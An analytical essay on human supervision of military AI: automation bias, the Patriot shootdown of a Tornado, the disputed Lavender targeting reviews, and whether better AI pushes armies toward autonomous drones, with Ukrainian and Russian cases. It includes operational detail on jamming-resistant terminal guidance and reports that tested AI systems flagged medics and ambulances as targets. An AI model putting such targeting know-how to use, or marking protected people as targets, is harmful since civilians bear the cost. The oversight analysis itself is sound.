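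People also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, by rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

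Time pressure is the most obvious cause of automation bias. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* describes a hypothetical fighter pilot who supervises armed drones in combat. If a drone's software suddenly sends a list of targets, the pilot may not notice that one of them is a civilian aircraft wrongly tagged as a threat.

Workload has a similar effect even when no single decision is urgent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that two AI companies, Anthropic and Perplexity, have warned of "approval fatigue", in which users who see enough confirmation prompts get into the habit of approving them without scrutiny.

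When a system's output is opaque, even a rested and unhurried supervisor has little to examine. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a human in the loop is a real safeguard only if that person "can independently see into the loop". It adds that people who see a machine's answer before forming their own are more likely to agree with it.

A program's good record can make its operator less careful, and of the causes of weak supervision, this one makes it hardest to treat intelligence and autonomy as separate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. An officer who reviews 50 targets a day from a program that is wrong once in 500 will meet a mistake about every ten days, and may have stopped checking carefully by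 then. Engineers can therefore weaken supervision by improving a program, even if they don't change its permissions.

People may also defer to a machine, often unconsciously, because they will feel less guilt if the decision turns out badly. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, calls this "moral buffering".

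### What the experiments found

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds in each of ten rounds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst. The instructions described this adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in training. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could then change their answer.

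Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. It was an estimated 20 per cent for those with the least, 25 per cent for those in the middle, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. People who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice about 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right.

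These figures include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure reliance on advice, which is sometimes sensible. Kahn and colleagues counted the mistakes separately when they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using only the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8 per cent of the time and the civilians 18 per cent.

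Both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted incorrect advice, and the cadets were no better than the civilians in this respect. The cadets did pay more attention to how well tested the adviser was. Their training may explain why they did better, but the experiment cannot establish that. It also did not test errors of omission.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) contradicts the usual fear more directly. The study tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. Its abstract, in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky, who ran the experiments with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when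 the information came from human intelligence officers. More detailed information closed the gap.

That is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically defer to machines. It is weaker evidence that they would catch a machine's mistakes, because someone can trust software less than a colleague and still approve most of what it proposes.

Dobos and colleagues showed 81 Australian trainee officers short clips of a stranger approaching friendly troops, and asked them to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips carried labels like those of image-recognition software. These labels might correctly name a rifle or wrongly call it a camera. They made no detectable difference to the officers' decisions, apparently because the trainees trusted their own eyes.

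*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found that people often deferred to a robot's random advice when they could no longer see the evidence. Participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which it had carried. A robot that had told them it could make mistakes gave its own opinion, which was random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their answers in 58 per cent of cases in the first experiment, with 135 people, and 67 per cent in the second, with 423. In the first experiment, accuracy fell from 72 per cent to 54 per cent when the robot disagreed.

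People who thought the robot more intelligent were also more likely to defer to it. This supports the critic's argument, but the robot had no real intelligence, so the belief that it was intelligent was enough.

What participants could see is a plausible explanation for the results of these two studies, though the groups also differed in many other ways, including military training. The Australian trainees could watch the stranger's hands, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory to compare with the robot's opinion. An officer who approves targets from a ranked list may be closer to the position of Holbrook's participants.

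People also defer to human advisers. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then posed a dilemma about sacrificing soldiers or civilians. Just under half changed their answer on the adviser's recommendation, whether the adviser was a robot or a human. Of the 30 who did, 28 changed it again when they received the opposite recommendation.

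### What the Patriot crews could check

When an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, its crew had very little to check the system's classification against. According to the British defence ministry's 2004 summary of its inquiry, the system classified the Tornado as an anti-radar missile because the way it was flying matched criteria broad enough to cover many such missiles. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and believed the missile was heading for them. They sent an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no answer, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed.

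The one check available could not distinguish the aircraft from an enemy missile, because a missile would not have answered either. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had no direct link to headquarters and could not see the wider airspace. Their training had focused on recognising threats, not false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

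People can make this kind of mistake without any time pressure. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people who supervised AI coding agents. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident in every task, although they found the defects much more often in some tasks than in others. Activity and confidence are therefore poor signs that supervision is working.

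According to Scharre, nobody approved the shot in the second Patriot shootdown of that war, because the battery fired by itself. Horowitz and Kahn blame the two losses on a chain of human and machine failures, to which the habit of leaving the system on its automatic settings contributed. Fixing that habit would have required new orders and better training, but no change to the system's intelligence.

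### Lavender and the Gospel

The most serious allegations of rubber-stamping concern Israel's war in Gaza. Israeli forces used two decision-support systems there: the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender, which deals with people. In early November 2023, less than a month into the war, the army said its targeting division had identified more than 12,000 targets in Gaza.

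In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and its Hebrew partner Local Call published an investigation based on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender had at one point marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking whether the person was a man. The officers also said the army adopted Lavender widely even though it had examined a sample of several hundred names and found the system wrong about 10 per cent of the time.

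The army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts had to verify independently that each target was lawful. Citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, Kahn and colleagues write that the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably incorrect, and that the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept.

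The review times therefore remain disputed, and the army could help settle the dispute by publishing records of how long its officers took and how many names they rejected. The two accounts point to different faults. If officers spent 20 seconds on each name, they were barely supervising the system, but if commanders knowingly accepted a 10 per cent error rate, people made the important decision and may have made it badly. At that rate, 3,700 of the 37,000 people named would have been wrongly marked.

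Shereshevsky worries about how many targets an army could attack with AI, even if every target were lawful and every review careful. The law of war permits attacks on military targets but does not require them, and armies have usually left many alone, partly because they could not find or strike them all. He imagines a human team that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 in a day, more than 180 times the rate. Officers who judge each target separately may never ask whether the army should attack so many. His argument is theoretical, and he leaves open whether a hostile army without such software would destroy much less.

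### What would make approval real

The person who approves an attack needs information that does not come from the system under review. If the target is a vehicle, this might be live video from another drone, and if it is a person, a source that the program did not use. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring people to deliberate before they see the machine's recommendation, which has reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. An officer could record a judgement about each vehicle before seeing the program's label.

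The time available for each review depends partly on the number of names and officers. Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take one officer about 206 hours. At 20 minutes each, it would take more than 12,000 hours, or about seven weeks for 30 officers working eight hours a day. An army that wants careful reviews must assign enough officers or shorten the list.

Training should cover the machine's typical mistakes as well as the enemy's typical behaviour. The Tornado inquiry found such training lacking. Officers also need to be allowed to refuse in practice, not only on paper. War on the Rocks (2026) argues that doctrine, commanders' attitudes and how they evaluate their staff determine whether officers treat judgement as a duty or as a delay. If a unit praises officers for the number of targets they process, a refusal counts against them.

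Finally, somebody has to measure how well officers catch the program's mistakes. Adding known mistakes to the target list during exercises and counting how many the officers find is a better test than the refusal rate. Suppose a program proposes 1,000 targets, 100 of which are wrong. If officers refuse 20, at least 80 wrong targets get through, even if every refusal was justified. If they refuse 100 at random, they catch only about ten of the wrong ones. A low refusal rate is not always a bad sign, because officers should rarely refuse a program that is rarely wrong.

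### Meaningful human control and meaningful human command

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 as a standard that every weapon should have to meet. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) describes a case the standard should exclude, in which a person sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on, and each press fires a weapon. That person fires the weapon but has no meaningful control over it.

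They propose three components. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must have enough information about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to ensure the attack is lawful. And designers, testers and trainers must make sure people can control the weapon effectively.

Horowitz and Scharre want a standard that ordinary warfare could meet, so they reject a stricter one from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts. The committee's standard would require full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate and a way to call off the attack. An archer could not meet it, and neither could a fighter pilot who has only seconds to decide and may rely entirely on sensors and computers for information about a distant aircraft.

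It is realistic to accept that information from machines can be enough, but the crew that shot down the Tornado might then seem to have met the second component, even though they could not distinguish a missile from a friendly aircraft with a broken radio. The third component better explains what went wrong because it covers training and testing.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) think the idea of control is too restrictive for capable machines. They take up Devitt's phrase "meaningful human command" and argue that direct control cancels out the speed that makes such machines useful, and fails when the enemy cuts the radio link. They would treat the machine more like a junior officer under "mission command", in which commanders state a mission's purpose and limits and leave subordinates to work out how to achieve it. Their version relies on the ordinary structure of military command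 rather than on instructions written in advance, as Devitt's does.

| What approval needs | Horowitz and Scharre's "control" | Hepworth and colleagues' "command" |
|---|---|---|
| Independent information | Enough to judge whether the attack is lawful, though it may all come from machines | The machine explains its options and reports during the mission |
| Time | No minimum | Mostly before the mission |
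| Training | Required | Required, including practice with the machine |
| Authority to refuse | Implied by a conscious decision | The commander sets limits, and the machine chooses within them |
| A measured rate of refusal | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a robotic vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the vehicle to report any detour that would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the way, and the best detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle's request for guidance does not get through, so it takes the detour. The commander approves the detour after the vehicle has started it.

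This is sensible for an ambulance, but a weapon that exceeded its limits because it had lost contact might kill people before anyone could object, and later approval would not restrain it. Meaningful human command could still work for weapons if losing contact always reduced what they were allowed to do. Even then, the commander would be supervising a mission, and the machine would have real autonomy within it.

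### When supervision can be repaired, and when it cannot

The critic is right that a signature proves little, and that a machine's ability can erode the supervision behind that signature. But every repair described above leaves the machine's intelligence unchanged. If an army gave its officers 20 minutes for each name instead of 20 seconds, the program would still rank the same people in the same order, but its effective autonomy would fall. Intelligence and autonomy must therefore be different properties.

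The objection does mean that governments should measure autonomy by what supervisors do as well as by what the software permits. They also need to test again after an upgrade, since officers may relax when a program improves. The way people work with military AI affects its risks too, and Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* calls it a myth that the main risks lie in the technology itself or in ever more autonomous capabilities.

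More officers can get through a long list faster by dividing it, but they cannot speed up a single urgent decision in the same way, because ten officers cannot check one radar contact in a tenth of the time. Suppose a missile flying at 300 metres per second appears on a ship's radar 15 kilometres away. The crew has 50 seconds before it hits. At 900 metres per second, the crew has less than 17 seconds, and the defensive gun needs some of that time. If a proper check takes two minutes, training cannot make the crew's approval meaningful in either case.

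Horowitz and Scharre note that at least 30 countries own defensive systems for attacks that come too fast for human approval. Crews can switch off systems such as Phalanx but do not approve each shot. Adding an approval button would delay the shot and make the operator answerable for a decision they had no time to make. It is more honest to call these weapons autonomous and restrict where crews may use them.

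Some attacks fall between these cases because the deadline is short but the commander can tolerate missing it. A writer in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, describes a commander who must answer for targets recommended by software that the commander cannot fully audit, "on a clock that closes in ninety seconds". Australia's defence AI policy of March 2026 sets out principles for this situation but no operational standard. If 90 seconds is too short to verify a target, the commander can let it escape, a choice that a ship's crew facing a missile does not have.

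## Does growing machine intelligence lead militaries to grant more autonomy?

Many people expect armies to let weapons attack without human supervision more often as AI improves. This expectation combines three claims. Greater machine intelligence might make unsupervised attacks feasible, because machines could do tasks that used to need a person. It might make them attractive, because an army that allowed them would gain an advantage. Or it might make them inevitable, so that no army with capable machines would keep people in charge of them for long. Each claim needs its own evidence, because an army can decline to use a weapon that works, even if using it would bring an advantage.

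### Pressures older than AI

Scharre, in *Autonomous Weapons and the Future of War* (2018), expects no machine in the foreseeable future to match the breadth and flexibility of human thinking. He gives speed and the loss of communications as reasons an army might still take the person out of the loop. The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) adds danger and the need for great endurance on some missions. A shortage of operators and fear of a rival's weapons also encourage militaries to grant more autonomy.

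| Pressure | Why the person drops out | A simple weapon that met it | Answers that keep a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No radio link | The operator cannot see or steer the weapon | The Wren torpedo, which homed in on propeller noise | A cable, relay stations or radios that resist jamming |
| Attacks too fast for people | Approval would come after impact | Phalanx | Earlier detection |
| Too few people | Nobody is free to watch each weapon | Landmines, which guard ground without sentries | Software that takes over routine work |
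| Fear of a rival's weapons | Waiting for approval might mean losing | None in particular | Agreements, or better defences |

None of these pressures requires an intelligent weapon. Radio barely penetrates seawater, so torpedoes operated without a communications link decades before image-recognition software existed. In the 1980s, the US Navy had an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk cruise missile that Scharre classifies as fully autonomous.

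Other Tomahawks of that decade navigated by comparing the ground below with stored pictures, according to Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN (2026), a Ukrainian research group and a news site. Russia's Kh-101 missile uses the same method. The missile's control unit weighs about 20 kilograms and has a processor that runs at roughly 25 megahertz. A computer the size of a credit card can now make the same comparison, so a cheap drone can carry it.

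Fear of rivals does not depend on machine intelligence either. In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, asked how America should respond if competitors' machines made decisions faster, "even if they're bad". Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, warned that year that others would be less constrained. In Kramer's *Enter the killer robots* (2026), Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister for six months in 2026, called autonomous weapons "the new nuclear weapons".

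### How terminal guidance works

In Ukraine, the strongest pressure toward more autonomy comes from jamming. Pilots steer small "first-person-view" drones by live video from the drone's camera, and jammers drown out the radio signals between pilot and drone. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment out to 200 or 300 metres. Hills and buildings also block the signal. Even a working link can have a delay of two or three seconds, during which a vehicle moving at 60 kilometres an hour travels 33 to 50 metres.

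Terminal guidance, or "last-mile" guidance, moves the final stage of steering onto the drone:

1. The pilot flies the drone to the area and looks for a target in the video.
2. The pilot picks the target, and the software locks on to its image, in combat from about a kilometre away on average.
3. The drone follows that image with its own camera, correcting for wind and for the target's movements.
4. If jamming cuts the link, the drone carries on and strikes.

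A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers the last 300 metres to its target in 15 seconds, and it may need to fly without its pilot only for that long. Like the Wren, it has autonomy in steering but little in selecting targets.

In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025), a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex said his unit "simply could not" have hit what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away without an AI targeting system. He added that the software has learned to recognise cars and motorcycles, and that if he places his mark roughly, it moves the mark on to the vehicle. If two cars stood close together, the software might therefore determine which one the drone hit.

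### How well it works, and how many drones have it

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, so one or two drones can achieve what would otherwise take eight or nine. These figures come from interviews with soldiers and with manufacturers, who have an interest in reporting high success rates. A strike also counts as successful if it lands within a "reasonable" distance of its target, which might mean hitting a tank anywhere rather than at its weakest point.

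The gain from terminal guidance depends on the drone pilot's skill. Highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time, so a system that succeeds 70 to 80 per cent of the time would multiply their success rate by 1.4 to 2.7. Beginners gain far more, and can learn to use the automated features in half an hour to a day. Much of the value of terminal guidance to an outnumbered army is that it requires less skill.

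Manufacturers told CSIS that one widely used system hits vehicles moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour. But Bohdan, a pilot in Ukraine's 110th Brigade whose unit tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and did badly against vehicles on uneven ground.

In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly two million it ordered that year. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, estimated in Breaking Defense (2025) that the armed forces wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones they bought in 2025. No published count confirms that they reached that share. By November 2025, Ukraine had introduced dozens of guidance systems, some of them on thousands of drones.

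The Hornet is an American-made drone with a range of more than 200 kilometres. Ukraine used over 10,000 of them against targets inside Russia in three months, most with AI guidance, according to Rozouvan (2026) in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*. This is the best figure for 2026, but it comes from a single unnamed defence source. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* cites a Russian Telegram channel that puts the Hornet's success rate above 80 per cent. The channel has no reason to advertise a Ukrainian weapon, but it might exaggerate the threat to get better defences, and it may not know how many Hornets crashed on the way.

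### Is it feasible for a drone to choose its own target?

In March 2025, Bondar wrote that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield in Ukraine, mainly because AI was not good enough. The best evidence that this has changed comes from Zaporizhzhia, a city in the south-east. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone heading for a petrol station there hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men.

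Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators believe an operator programmed the drone to fly to a petrol station, and that the drone then chose the exact object to hit. This was most likely a propane tank, which its developers had trained it to recognise.

Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) reports that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones carried cameras and Nvidia Jetson Orins, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars, but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The computer in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so investigators could examine the terrain pictures that kept the drone on course and code that showed what it had been trained to attack.

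These clues are not equally strong. The missing antenna doesn't settle the question, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates wouldn't need one either. The computer shows only that the drone had enough processing power to recognise objects. The code bears directly on whether the drone chose its target, but the only public source for it is Ukrainian officials, whose country is at war with Russia. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model. Bondar called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

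It is also unclear how common these drones are. Ukraine says Russia has been testing them in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. According to DSnews, a Ukrainian commentator known as Flash spoke of mass use three days before the deaths, but Kramer's sources call the system experimental.

Ukraine has run similar tests. In *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, Kramer (2026) reports that Fedorov said a drone with no radio link had chosen its own targets in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea, but that Ukraine had not mass-produced it. Fedorov advocates such weapons and named this one among the technologies he might work on in the private sector.

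Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer, says that in mid-2024 ten Ukrainian drones cut their communications near the town of Chasiv Yar, then found and killed Russian soldiers without human approval. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that Ukraine has not confirmed this and officially has no weapons that kill without human approval. It adds that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception, which is hard to reconcile with terminal guidance unless the ban covers only the decision to strike.

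Descriptions of a drone seldom establish how much autonomy it has. Rozouvan cites a reference work that describes the Hornet as detecting, tracking and engaging targets autonomously, while RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, writes that such drones home in "semi-autonomously". Both descriptions could be true of the same drone on different missions. The maker of the Kargu-2, the drone in the UN report on Libya, says that a person must approve an attack, according to CEPA, a think tank in Washington.

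If the Ukrainian account of Zaporizhzhia is right, a cheap drone can choose an object with a distinctive shape at a place that a person has picked. Molfar and AIN argue that going from this to full autonomy no longer requires new technology, because existing products can search an area and attack what they find. Their claim is plausible if the drone only has to hit something of roughly the right kind.

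Progress in AI has made it feasible for drones to attack alone in more places, but it has not made all of those attacks lawful. Vals AI, an American company, described a scene with wounded people and medical staff to 14 AI systems, then tested how they identified targets in a picture. Leading systems flagged civilians, medics and ambulances as targets, according to Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* (2026).

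### What would an army gain by giving up the choice of target?

Terminal guidance already gets a drone through the jamming around its target, so an army needs another reason to let the drone choose the target too. One reason is to reach moving targets, such as lorries, far behind the front. A pilot can find these only if the drone can send back video, which requires satellites or a chain of relay stations. Molfar and AIN point out that a drone that searches by itself needs neither. It also needs no pilot near the front, where pilots have become prime targets.

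Fedorov mainly argues that robots should fight "wherever possible" because this saves soldiers' lives. Robots piloted from a safe distance would save many of those lives too, but Ukraine would still have to find and train the pilots.

The more an army minds hitting the wrong target, the more intelligent a drone must be before autonomy is attractive. Molfar and AIN write that even a 25 per cent error rate matters little if the drones are cheap and numerous. An army that wants 75 correct hits can launch 100 drones and accept the loss of the other 25, but those might hit a bus, a clinic or an empty field. Progress in AI therefore affects the decision more for an army that wants to spare civilians, because it has to wait until the software is good enough. An army that counts only the cost of the drones can accept poor recognition and has less reason to wait.

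### Capable systems that still wait for people

In June 2026, Ukraine announced that an interceptor drone had shot down a Shahed, a Russian attack drone, with 95 per cent of the engagement automated. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) attributes that figure to Fedorov. According to Odessa Journal, a person still selects the Shahed and authorises the attack before the interceptor takes over.

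Phalanx is much older and cruder than the Ukrainian system, yet it fires without human approval. The main difference is the time available. A propeller-driven Shahed flies at about 185 kilometres an hour and takes nearly five minutes to cover 15 kilometres, a distance a missile can cross in 50 seconds. Ukraine kept a person in the loop, apparently because there was time for one, even though a Shahed has nobody on board.

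Armed forces have also given up some autonomous weapons. The anti-ship Tomahawk is out of service, and the United States cancelled LOCAAS and Tacit Rainbow, two experimental weapons that Scharre lists with the Tomahawk. Accidents seem to have had less effect. Scharre still counted Patriot among supervised autonomous weapons in 2018, 15 years after it shot down two friendly aircraft.

AI can also make supervision easier. CSIS found that recognition software lets drone operators concentrate on larger decisions, and CEPA describes most onboard AI as a way to relieve tired and overloaded people. A pilot who no longer has to steer the last kilometre could use the time to check the next target, but an army could instead have that pilot fly another drone. Russia reportedly favours having each pilot fly more drones. A source in its arms industry told the news agency TASS that new software lets one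 operator control several at once, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025). The software would be equally capable in both cases, but an operator flying several drones would give each one less attention.

### What governments have chosen

American policy permits autonomous weapons after a review, but current plans mostly leave the final decision to a person. Small Wars Journal cites the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets designed to accompany piloted fighters. They are meant to have more autonomy in sensing and coordination, but not to take over the decision to use force. In 2017 General Paul Selva, then the second-highest American officer, predicted a "raucous debate" over that restriction and said he wanted to keep it. In 2016 the Defense Science Board had argued that AI had brought the value of autonomy to a "tipping point" and that the Pentagon must move faster,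 partly because adversaries would.

Russia appears to have given its weapons more autonomy with less advanced technology. Molfar and AIN write that it is deliberately moving toward weapons that find, classify and attack targets on their own. Both sources are Ukrainian and are describing an enemy, but the Zaporizhzhia drones fit their account. Russia and the United States take more similar public positions than their weapons suggest. In September 2026, UNN reported that the two countries had weakened draft UN rules, which no longer require a person to check each target.

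How much autonomy China grants its weapons is harder to establish. China bought the Harpy from Israel and reportedly copied it, so it has been willing to own a weapon that picks its own targets. But the Harpy needs no modern AI, and owning it does not show how much autonomy China gives its newer systems.

The United States has not handed more decisions to machines than Russia has, even though its forces plan strikes with some of the world's most capable AI models and Russia put a consumer-grade computer in a cheap drone. This suggests that intelligence alone does not determine autonomy. But the two countries also face different conditions. Russia is fighting a long war under heavy jamming, while American forces faced far less interference over Iran.

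### Separating AI progress from battlefield conditions

A better comparison is between two kinds of small drone used in the same war, radio-controlled and fibre-optic. A fibre-optic drone unrolls a cable that carries its video and the pilot's commands. Jammers cannot block the cable, so the pilot can steer the drone until it hits. Both armies use these drones, and Bohdan expected them to become more common. Either kind could carry the same recognition software, but a radio-controlled drone needs it much more because jamming can cut its link to the pilot. Jamming therefore explains much of the demand for terminal guidance, and an army that avoids jamming by using a cable can leave the pilot in control.

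Progress in AI better explains the timing. Russian jamming was already defeating drones in 2022, when the American company Skydio found that its older model kept losing contact with its pilots. Skydio responded with a new model that resists jamming and can navigate without satellites. Terminal guidance could not spread until small, cheap computers could run the software.

The attack on the petrol station is the best evidence that AI progress itself pushes militaries to grant more autonomy. A petrol station does not move, so a person could have marked one of its tanks on a photograph before launch. The drone had to navigate without a link, but nothing about jamming, speed or a shortage of pilots required it to choose which tank to hit. Ukrainian officials do not know why Russia picked such targets for its tests. The most likely explanation is that Russian engineers had software that might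 be able to choose a target and wanted to see whether it worked.

Some people who call autonomous weapons inevitable have a stake in them. Maksym Savanevskyi, communications director of The Fourth Law, which sells drone guidance, gave an interview to LB.ua in October 2026 headlined "It is already impossible to stop development". A more worrying reason, given in Small Wars Journal, is that soldiers under pressure could make unsupervised attacks routine before their governments have agreed to them. A software update can change what a weapon does within a week, while military rules take years.

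Ukraine has about as much reason as any country to let drones choose their own targets. It is outnumbered, its enemy jams its radios, and it has software that can apparently do the job. Yet at the end of July 2026 it was still only testing such a drone. Poor reliability, as well as principle, may explain the delay. If so, better AI would remove part of the obstacle. More intelligent machines therefore greatly expand the autonomy that armies can grant, but do much less to compel armies to grant it. If armies routinely let weapons choose targets even when they had good links, enough time and enough operators, that would be evidence that growing autonomy is inevitable. The closest case is the drones over Zaporizhzhia, which seem to have been a trial.
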